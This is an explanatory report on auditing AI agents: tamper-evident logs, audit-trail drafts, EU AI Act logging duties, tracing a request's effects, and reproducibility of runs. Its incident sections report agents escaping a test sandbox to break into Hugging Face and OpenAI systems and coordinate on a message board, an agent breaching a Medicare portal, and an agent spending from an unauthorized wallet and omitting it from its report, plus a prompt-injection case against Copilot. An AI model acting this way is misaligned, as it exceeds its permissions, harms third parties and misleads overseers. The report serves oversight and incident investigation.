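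The recorder should therefore run where the agent cannot write, as a separate process under a separate account, with a signing key that neither the agent nor the harness can use. The harness may send entries to the store but should not have permission to change or delete them. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues also blocked every network route except the one through the logging proxy, because preventing tampering is not enough if the agent can bypass the recorder. Few developers isolate the recorder this way yet. None of the 16 agent frameworks in their audit kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

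### Delay and storage

Delay is not a good reason to leave a log unprotected. Aegis, the tool-call checker described earlier, signs and hash-chains its records, which puts it at level 3 on the integrity scale. Its median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call includes this protection, as well as sending the call to a separate service and checking it against the rules. At that rate, a run with 200 tool calls would take about 1.7 seconds longer. Anchoring can happen in the background, so it needn't delay the agent.

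Keeping a second, outside log takes more storage. For the GPT-5.5 runs and later runs of two more harnesses, Dai and colleagues needed an outside log at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. The log they actually kept was 2.78 times the size of those records, because two harnesses rewrote their entire record at every step and the researchers saved each copy.

Even so, text takes little space to store. The earlier estimate for saving an agent's full state was about 560 kilobytes for a ten-step run. A company with 10,000 such runs a day would accumulate roughly one terabyte in six months, and an outside log at the higher ratio would add nearly three more. Screenshots, videos and large datasets could make the total much higher.

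### Recovering authorship when logs are missing

A log may be lost, or someone may copy an agent's text into a report without recording where it came from. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing, which can recover part of the missing information from the text itself. While each agent writes, the software uses a secret key to slightly shift the probabilities of the agent's next words. An auditor with the keys can later scan the text for the resulting patterns and estimate which agent wrote which part.

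In tests with four to six cooperating agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, attribution fell to 21.51%–24.45%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for other methods. The results of the harder test are hard to interpret because random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, although the other methods' scores suggest that the measure is stricter than simple guessing.

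The method must be installed before the run and requires control over how the model selects words, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have. It identifies only who wrote a piece of text, so it can't recover a deleted tool call, show whether the agent followed a rule, or repair an altered record.

### Two drafts for a common standard

Two proposals from 2026 would make audit records from different companies easier to combine. Both are Internet-Drafts that individuals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed them or made them standards.

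| | *Agent Audit Trail* | *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* |
|---|---|---|
| What it specifies | A record format with eleven mandatory fields | Roles, types of record and links between them, with example records |
| Who writes the records | The agent | The user's software, each agent and each outside service |
| Protection | Mandatory hash chain, optional signatures | Optional attestation and transparency log |
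| Version | First, 29 March 2026 | Second, 7 September 2026 |
| Expiry date | 29 September 2026 | 11 March 2027 |

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a format that a developer could implement almost immediately. Each record includes the agent's identifier and version, the type of action, its outcome and the digest of the previous record. Outcomes include "denied", so the log can record refused tool calls. The model's identifier is optional, so a record can omit one of the first things an investigator needs.

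The chain also doesn't cover its last record, because each record stores the digest of the one before. Somebody could edit the last record undetected unless the agent had signed it, and the signature would come from the agent's own key. By default, then, the format protects an agent's account from later changes but does not protect against an agent that writes a false account.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in the draft *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, address that problem by having each party record its own behaviour. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, after the request passes through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. If each agent had kept a record with a shared identifier, someone could compare the records and find where the request for a cheap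 flight was lost. They also separate the audit store from the agent, because an agent's record of itself can't settle a dispute with a third party. They allow each agent to run its own store, but acknowledge that this requires more trust in the agent's operator.

The two proposals are compatible in principle, since Sharif's format could supply the agent's part of the wider trail. But developers are still far from being able to implement the architecture consistently. Zhao discusses a third draft, on identity management for AI agents, which an IETF working group has adopted. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields omit details such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields couldn't show whether an email had left the company.

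### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its logging duties on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III covers uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The Act doesn't treat a system as high-risk merely because it is an agent. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but the expense agent probably would not.

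The law distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system or put it on the market under their name, from *deployers*, who use it in their work.

| Provision | Duty |
|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider writes technical documentation that demonstrates compliance |
| Article 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | The provider keeps logs under its control for at least six months |
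| Article 26 | The deployer keeps logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 also requires the logs to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The six months in Article 19 are a minimum. According to the full rule in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the period has to suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change it. Banks and similar institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

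The technical documentation describes the system rather than any single run. Under Annex IV, it must include the system's version, the versions of relevant software, how the provider developed the system and what the provider changed later. Providers must keep it for ten years, as the software company Flux Point Studios notes in its guide to the Act. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form.

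None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Sharif's draft still gives the old date.

The same regulation moved machinery out of the main Annex I regime. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, including ones that reflect Article 19, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

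Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could be hard to apply to agents. A provider might replace the model, add a tool and rewrite the instructions within a month, and the regulation doesn't specify which of these counts as a significant design change. A provider relying on the exemption would need good version records to show what had changed since that date.

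### What the duties leave unspecified

Article 12 states the purposes of logging but, for most systems, doesn't list the fields a log must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, where logs must record, among other things, the times of use, the database searched and the people who verified the results. For other systems, the Act doesn't specify whether a log should contain the arguments passed to a tool, a refused action, the harness's settings or the chain of delegated authority.

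Article 12 also doesn't specify who should write the log, whether it needs a hash chain, or how to establish that it is complete. As Zhao points out, a company could have the required logging and still be unable to prove, for example, that a person approved every email. The duty to keep logs under Articles 19 and 26 covers only those under the provider's or deployer's control, so if an agent uses six outside services, neither article requires anyone to assemble the complete trail.

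Standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Until they are available, people can reasonably disagree about which records are enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. This is a plausible reading of Article 12's purposes, but its wording doesn't expressly require records of roles or oversight.

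### How much to keep, and for how long

Keeping everything gives an investigator the best chance of answering a question that nobody anticipated. It also creates a large collection of private messages, business secrets and perhaps passwords. The theft of Cloudflare's support cases showed how much damage attackers can do with such a collection. The AI Act doesn't override data-protection law, so a company can't justify keeping personal data indefinitely just by calling it an audit trail.

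One answer is to store digests instead of content, as Sharif's format does for a tool's arguments and the Pollard recorder does in much the same way for refused steps. But nobody can read the recipient's address from a digest, so unless the company kept the original elsewhere, the auditor can't check even a simple rule against external email. A better design keeps the fields that the company's rules depend on, such as the recipient and the approval, in readable form, and hashes the message and each attachment separately. Short or predictable content also needs a random value in the hash, as harness settings do.

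Another answer is encryption. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each event by default and lets the company disclose one event without exposing the rest. *aiAuthZ* deletes the encrypted contents after a set period and logs the deletion as a new entry. Its hash chain covers the decisions and the digests of the contents, but not the encrypted data, so the chain can still be verified after the deletion. Sharif replaces a deleted record with a *tombstone*, a marker that holds its place in the chain. Sharif's digests cover the entire record, so the tombstone has to preserve the original digest, which nobody can recompute once the content is gone.

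Redaction also has limits as a privacy measure. An entry that reads "Maria approved an email at 09:02" still identifies Maria even after the company redacts the email itself. Replacing her name with a pseudonym helps, but the company then has to protect the list that links the two as carefully as the original log.

For most companies, the best compromise is probably to keep two layers of records for different periods. A small record of actions, versions, approvals and digests can last for years, with access limited to people who investigate incidents, while the encrypted contents expire much sooner. The company also needs a way to stop deletion as soon as it suspects a problem. Keeping the contents for six months leaves little margin. In the Drift case, the intruder first entered Salesloft's GitHub account in March, and some customers learned of the theft only in late August. With a six-month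 limit, the earliest relevant logs would have started to disappear within days or weeks of the investigation's start.

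## Establishing the consequences

Even a complete and well-protected log usually records nothing about a request after the reply to it. To find out what the request changed, an investigator has to examine the system that received it. Finding out whether the change did any harm may also require evidence that isn't stored on any computer.

### From a request to its effects

Suppose the expense agent pays Maria €412 for her Paris hotel.

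| What to establish | In this case | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Action requested | The model wrote a tool call to pay Maria €412 | The trace |
| Action executed | The bank processed a payment order | The bank's log |
| Change of state | €412 moved from the company's account to Maria's | The two accounts |
| Harm or benefit | Maria got her money back, or the company paid a claim it should have refused | The travel policy, Maria and the accounts department |

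When an agent requests a payment, an approval rule can stop the request before it reaches the bank. The bank can also process the payment, only for the money to come back because the recipient has closed her account. If the company pays the wrong person but recovers the money the same day, it has lost very little. An agent can also cause harm without changing the database, for example by reading a patient's file without permission.

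As Anthropic's booking example showed, an agent's message that a flight is booked doesn't prove that the reservation exists. A web page can also confirm an order that doesn't exist, so the WebArena benchmark checks the shop's internal records for the order. Even a real reservation may be for the wrong day, so somebody also has to compare it with what the user wanted.

### Checks before, during and after an action

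A harness that can spend money or change important data could collect evidence of its effects as follows:

1. Before the run, save the state that the agent may change, such as the account's balance and recent transactions.
2. Give each intended action a unique identifier, send it with the request, and reuse it if the request has to go out again. A service that supports such identifiers can then recognise a repeat.
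3. Save the receipt from the receiving service, with its own transaction number, the time and the status.
4. After the run, save the state again and compare. Every difference should have a matching action, and every completed action should have produced the expected difference.
5. Calculate the correct result independently and compare it with the actual one.
6. Match the agent's log with the service's log, using the identifiers. An entry in only one of them needs an explanation.

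*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping records of a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the interaction. The records from during the interaction would reveal an item that the agent added and then removed. Comparing states also picks up changes made by other people and programs, so it does not show who made a change.

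The independent calculation in step 5 is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents in software that changes while they work, includes a task in which the agent approves insurance claims. The correct payment is the claim minus the deductible, up to the policy's current limit. For a claim of €900 with a deductible of €100 and a limit of €700, that is €700. If the limit falls to €600 during the run, a check that still uses the €700 limit will pass the wrong payment and reject the right one. A check can also be too narrow. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer.

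### A payment that timed out

Suppose that the bank doesn't reply to the payment request within 30 seconds. The harness tries again, and two seconds later the bank returns the status "accepted". The harness's record of replies would look the same in all of these cases:

| First request | Second request | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the bank | Accepted, but rejected later because the account was blocked | None |
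| Never reached the bank | Accepted and paid | One |
| Paid, but the reply got lost | Had the same identifier, so the bank did not pay again | One |
| Paid, but the reply got lost | Had a new identifier, so the bank paid again | Two |

"Accepted" here means only that the bank took the order. The bank's request log would show whether one or two orders arrived, but not whether the money moved. The balance is more informative: if the account held €5,000 beforehand, it should now hold €5,000 after no payment, €4,588 after one or €4,176 after two. But if a customer paid in €412 during the same hour, two payments would also leave €4,588.

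The bank's list of completed transactions settles the question. The investigator searches it for both requests' identifiers and counts the payments. If an entry is still pending, the investigator has to wait, and the agent should also wait before telling Maria that she has been paid.

The identifier prevents a duplicate only if the harness creates it once for the intended payment. The Pollard recorder described earlier includes the attempt number in each step's identifier. That suits a trace, but a bank would treat every retry as a new payment. If the model responds to the timeout with a new tool call, the harness will probably treat it as a new action, which creates a similar problem. Basing the identifier on Maria's claim number would avoid both problems, though it could block a legitimate second payment for the same claim.

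If the bank did pay twice, Maria may return the extra €412 the next day. That would correct the balance, but the company may still owe a fee if another payment bounced in the meantime.

### Served, delivered and used

An agent sometimes does the wrong thing because it had the wrong information, and it can be hard to establish what information it had. Kadu and colleagues separate three events. An application *serves* a page when it sends the page out, and the page is *delivered* when it reaches the model as input. Neither event shows whether the model *used* the page, and the same is true of skills and retrieved documents.

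In one of their tasks, an agent books a clinic appointment, and the clinic moves the session to another location after the agent has seen the original one. They ran Claude Opus 5 under three conditions that differed only in what the agent saw when it came to confirm:

| Shown at confirmation | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link to the source | 2 of 16 |
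| The reminder, the link and the current location | 15 of 16 |

The location changed in the same way in all three conditions, which is good evidence that the model used the displayed location. However, this evidence comes from comparing groups of runs, and the logs of any single run still show only delivery. The result also depends on the task. When Opus 5 approved insurance claims, it checked the policy again without a reminder and got all ten right.

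Kadu and colleagues rule out other explanations before they count a failure against the agent. They check that the change happened after the agent had seen the old value, and that the model received the intended information. They score the run only after these checks, using the booking saved in the application rather than the agent's account of it. An investigator could follow the same order after a real accident. For example, an agent that followed last year's travel policy may never have received the new one, so the investigator would check that before blaming the agent.

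The method also detected corrupted evidence in 25 of 39 corrupted runs produced by outsiders, while simple log checks caught 4, but it still missed more than a third of the runs.

### When several components contributed

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups. *System factors* are part of the agent's design, such as its training, standing instructions and harness code. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with malicious text. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the term doesn't imply that the model has a human-like mind. One incident can involve all three, as when a web page contains hidden instructions, the harness fails to filter them out, and the model follows them and sends private data to a stranger.

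It is tempting to give each component a percentage of the blame, but this often doesn't work. Suppose the company repeats the hotel payment 1,000 times in a test account under each combination of two settings, with these invented results:

| | New identifier for each attempt | Same identifier for each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 30-second timeout | 20 double payments | None |
| 120-second timeout | None | None |

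Changing either setting prevents all 20 double payments. The measure of causal contribution discussed earlier compares the risk with and without a component, so each setting contributes 0.02. The two contributions add up to 0.04, although the total risk was only 0.02. Contributions can also add up to less than the total risk. If two skills both tell the agent to attach every document, removing just one changes nothing, so each seems to have contributed nothing.

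A more useful question is which change would have prevented the harm. Here the company should reuse the identifier, because that protects against both slow replies and replies that never arrive, while a longer timeout helps only with slow ones.

Combinations of changes can surprise developers too. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together.

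As with the steps in a trace, timing alone doesn't establish the cause. If the double payments began the day after a model upgrade, it is reasonable to suspect the upgrade, but the bank may have become slower on the same day. The company can test this by running the old model against the slow bank.

### Reconstructing the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Both companies began investigating, and neither knew at first that the other was looking at the same events.

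| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents enter and move through Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems |
| 20 July | The companies' evidence matches |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' involvement |

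According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after an intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Each match might have had an innocent explanation, but together they made a strong case that the agents were involved in the intrusion.

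The investigation made the connection within a day of starting, but OpenAI's records contained warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal software store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

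OpenAI concluded that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents' software had left files identifying the servers it ran on, which helped confirm how far the intrusion had spread.

### Counting the agents

METR found the altered commands mentioned earlier while investigating the agents' behaviour in this incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and METR published the report on 26 August.

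The main record was a copy of the part of the software store that the agents had used as a message board. It held about 20 million files and folders. The names of the agents' messages began with the same two letters, which narrowed the search to 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of larger files. After reassembling them, METR had more than 70,000 messages and files.

The other record was a set of transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and written reasoning. At first METR had only about 285, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, METR received a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped the first and came from a simple search for transcripts that mentioned the message board. METR estimates that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the message board and about 700 in the attack.

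To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But many transcripts had gaps, so METR had only a bit over 90% of the actions. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

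Nobody could read that much text in six days, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of model access. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were also running GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR found that the model sometimes adopted the agents' point of view too readily in its analysis. The researchers checked what they could by hand but expect that some errors remain.

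### What caused the attack, and what stayed unknown

OpenAI's timeline includes agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May. Those agents were doing unrelated research work, and OpenAI has no evidence of a connection to the July attack. Agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July. That break-in was not a step in the attack either, and it led staff to the Hugging Face intrusion only because they kept investigating.

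Some of the agents' changes to systems had no known consequences. For example, the agents replaced a trusted software package in OpenAI's store with one of their own. OpenAI confirmed this but found no evidence that any other task had downloaded or run the new package.

Impossible tasks probably contributed to the attack. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. However, hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board. Rerunning the test with only solvable tasks would help separate the effect of impossible tasks from the effect of longer work. METR could not do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

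The two reports also differ on the motive. OpenAI describes an attempt to find the answers online. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many already believed their tasks were impossible. The agents could have had both aims, and counting the servers they entered is much easier than determining which aim mattered more.

METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It also can't rule out that agents deleted or edited messages, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained wide access to the system that held it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review, which excluded the break-in to the company's own systems. METR had no access to the transcripts from that break-in.

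### Two effects discovered months later

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had noted the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the responsible agency at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next day.

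The email said that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister said much the same later that month, adding "at this stage". This caution was sensible because OpenAI's review could show what its own records contained, but checking it independently would require the portal's logs from June.

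*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the other, much less serious case. On 26 June, OpenAI asked an agent to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run it on a test network, where the tokens have little real value. The agent had no permission to spend tokens, but it found a wallet it could use, charged the fees to it and finished the job. Its final report left out the spending, which OpenAI discovered only on 25 September, in an audit of earlier runs. The task had succeeded, so a check of the app alone would have found nothing wrong, but OpenAI could have caught the problem on the first day by comparing the fees paid with the wallets the agent was allowed to use.

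*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports other delays at OpenAI, which took months to discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical.

### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues list the information that would help investigators find the causes of an incident. They separate what should go into the incident report from more sensitive material that companies should keep and provide on request:

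| Type of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the harness, including reasoning, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system versions, public documentation and non-sensitive settings | Training details, change logs and, for serious incidents, access to the harness code and the same model |
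| Tool information | Each tool's version, its functions, the data it can reach and its access requirements | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

They suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it for risky uses or when an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic's 30-day default as an example of practice in 2025. That would have been too short for the wallet case, which OpenAI discovered after 91 days, and probably for the Medicare breach. The list also mostly covers the records of a single agent and its tools. In the July incident, investigators also needed the shared message board, because no agent's transcript contained the whole exchange.

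The framework is a proposal. Its main worked example shows how little an outsider can establish without these records. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private information. Ezell and colleagues could identify the hidden instructions and the failure to filter them, but they couldn't tell from public sources whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft's public notices did not include the prompts and reasoning that could help distinguish these two failures, which may need different fixes.

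## Reproducing a run

After an accident, an investigator may want to know whether the agent would do the same thing again. People use "reproducing a run" to mean several operations, each of which helps answer a different question.

### Four operations with one name

In the run discussed earlier, Maria's expense agent drafted an email with a bank statement attached, and the harness refused to send it. Somebody could reproduce that run in any of these ways:

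| Operation | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The harness runs again on the recorded responses of the model and tools, without calling either | What happened at each step, and does the harness still refuse the draft? |
| Re-execution | The agent runs again in the same configuration and environment | Can this setup produce the same result today? |
| Repetition | The agent runs many times, and somebody counts the results | How often does the agent attach a bank statement? |
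| Regrading | Somebody applies a rule to the saved evidence, without running the agent | Was the draft acceptable under this rule? |

In a 2019 report, the US National Academies defined *reproducibility* as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It defined *replicability* as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question but each collect their own data. Regrading fits the definition of reproducibility well because it reanalyses the same data. It also tests the grading rule, which matters because Masters and colleagues changed scores by up to 20.9 points by regrading saved outputs. Repetition is closer to replicability because it collects new data.

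The team that first ran an agent usually also does the repeat runs, with the same agent and tasks. The Association for Computing Machinery, whose terms many computing conferences use, calls this "repeatability". It uses "reproducibility" for a different team using the original setup, and "replicability" for a different team using its own setup. A company that reruns its agent ten times has therefore shown less than an outside laboratory that builds a similar agent and gets similar results.

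### Replay and the reproducibility boundary

The Pollard recorder described earlier has a strict replay mode. When the harness reaches a step, the recorder looks up the result stored under that step's identifier, checks its digest and returns it. If anything doesn't match, the replay stops with an error instead of calling the model or tool. Syed and Silaghi tested this with a dummy operation that would have revealed any outside call, and found none in 155 replays. The recorder also rejected all 60 stored results they altered.

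A step's identifier also depends on the steps before it, so the replay doesn't mix up identical calls that have different correct answers, such as balance checks before and after a payment. In the same tests, a simpler store that matched calls only by their arguments reused a result from the wrong history 930 times.

"Replay" can also mean rerunning steps, which is riskier. The agent framework LangGraph, for example, can return to a saved point in a run, but it then reruns the later steps, which can include new calls to models and tools. An investigator should find out which kind of replay the software offers before using it.

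Syed and Silaghi define a "reproducibility boundary" for their experiments. Someone with the preserved records can recompute every total they published. Rerunning the trials that used hosted models would be a new experiment with random results, not an exact replay. Some of the original trials failed because a hosted model became unavailable after passing a preliminary check. Strict replay also can't restore the outside world to its earlier state or establish that a recorded response was correct. If the bank gave the agent a wrong balance in November, every replay will return that same balance.

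### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

The same prompt often produces different text, even at temperature zero. At that setting the software always picks the token that the model scores highest, but the scores can change slightly from run to run.

Computers store most numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 100 from the first pair and 0.8 from the second, then rounds their sum, 100.8, to 101.

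Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the variation arises mainly because a server processes several customers' requests together, in a *batch*. With a small batch, the software may split one long sum between several parts of the chip to keep them busy, while with a large batch it may give each part a whole sum. The order of the additions therefore depends on how many other people are using the service, which a customer cannot see or control. Many people have instead blamed parallel processing, on the theory that the order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The paper argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor 1,000 times gave exactly the same answer each time.

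In an experiment described in the same post, the laboratory sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, found a cause other than batch size. On one type of graphics processor, a prompt processed alone could still produce different answers because the default software for one part of the calculation wasn't repeatable. At the 280th token, one candidate's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to change the model's choice. The variation disappeared when they turned that software off. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that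 changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change the responses.

Using a higher temperature and recording the random seed doesn't avoid the problem. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how token probabilities changed when a prompt shared a batch with different requests. The changes were small for tokens that were nearly certain or nearly impossible, but significant for those with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. If a token's probability changes slightly, the same random number can select a different token.

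### Making the calculation repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's solution is *batch-invariant* computation. It rewrote the operations that add up many numbers so that they always add one request's numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The software ran more slowly because it could no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after one improvement.

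In the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, everyone in the batch pays this cost. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured what happened when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer. Total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their own system lets the other requests run normally and checks the one that needs to be repeatable:

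1. The server processes the prompt in a way that doesn't depend on other requests.
2. It generates a short stretch of the answer at full speed, in whatever batch is available.
3. The same model then goes over that stretch in a single pass of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
4. If the check produces the same tokens, the server releases them. Otherwise it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the checker's token at that point and discards the rest.
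5. The server also replaces its stored intermediate calculations with the checker's, so that small differences don't affect later tokens.

Checking many tokens in one pass is much faster than generating them one at a time, and mismatches are rare. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. Even when every request had to be repeatable, it recomputed under 2.5% of tokens in seven of eight workloads and at most 11% in the other.

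Speed had become a much smaller obstacle by late 2026. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast methods but stops the batch from influencing which one the software chooses. In tests on multi-processor systems, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and its main competitor, vLLM. Engineers have to tune Detent for the expected traffic, and its guarantee holds only while the tuned settings stay the same, so those settings belong in the resolved configuration.

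A server mode designed to make results reproducible may not work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the complete scores bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the server divided the prompt, and whether it reused earlier calculations. With a Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test. With a small Gemma model, neither vLLM's mode nor SGLang's passed any category completely. Differences in the scores don't always change the text, and Qin and colleagues don't treat every mismatch as a bug. But agents are especially prone to this variation, because each new turn sends a long history that the server may either retrieve from its cache or recalculate. Their system, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved that its scheduling and caching do not affect the results, provided that the low-level software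 behaves as specified.

These guarantees are also narrower than "same prompt, same answer" suggests. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gets repeatable answers by processing each prompt separately and then padding every batch to the same size. Its guarantee does not cover changes to the hardware, the low-level software, the number format or the number of processors that share the model. An investigator may therefore need the original type of machine as well as the original model. Customers of a hosted model can't install any of these systems themselves, so they depend on the provider to offer one.

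### From one token to a whole run

Even a small chance of divergence at each step can make a long run unlikely to repeat exactly. If each step has a 1% chance of diverging, independently of the others, a run of 200 steps repeats exactly with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. For at least a 90% chance of an exact repeat, the risk per step would have to be no more than about 0.05%.

The 1% figure is illustrative but plausible. When Qi and colleagues changed the other requests in the batch, the model wrote a different function call for two of 188 queries from a tool-use benchmark, or about 1%. A different function call can change the agent's later steps, so it can matter more than a different word in a comment.

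*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example of a small change in wording that did matter. An agent had to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. In one run, the agent then wrote that it would search for a particular class. It searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other run, it wrote that it would check the source code. It searched the whole folder, found the right place and completed the task.

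Runs usually diverged very early in this study. For DeepSWE-preview, one of the models tested, the median first difference came at token 5 with temperature 1 and at token 56 with temperature 0. Most runs would therefore differ before the agent made its first tool call, so an exact repeat of a long run would be extremely unlikely without deterministic serving. An exact repeat would also require the tools to behave identically, including in their timing and memory use.

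### How many runs a comparison needs

In the same study, Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much these differences affect scores. They tested three models in two scaffolds, each at temperature zero and at its recommended temperature. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of the ten runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

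Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier, and it could change how well the agent performed. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks on average at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature 0. If an auditor sets the temperature to zero to make a test easier to repeat, the result may not apply to the agent that customers use.

Suppose a company runs an old and a new agent *n* times each, and the standard deviation between runs is σ for both. The standard error of the difference between their average scores is

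*SE = σ√(2/n)*.

With σ = 1.5 points, a true improvement of two points would look like this:

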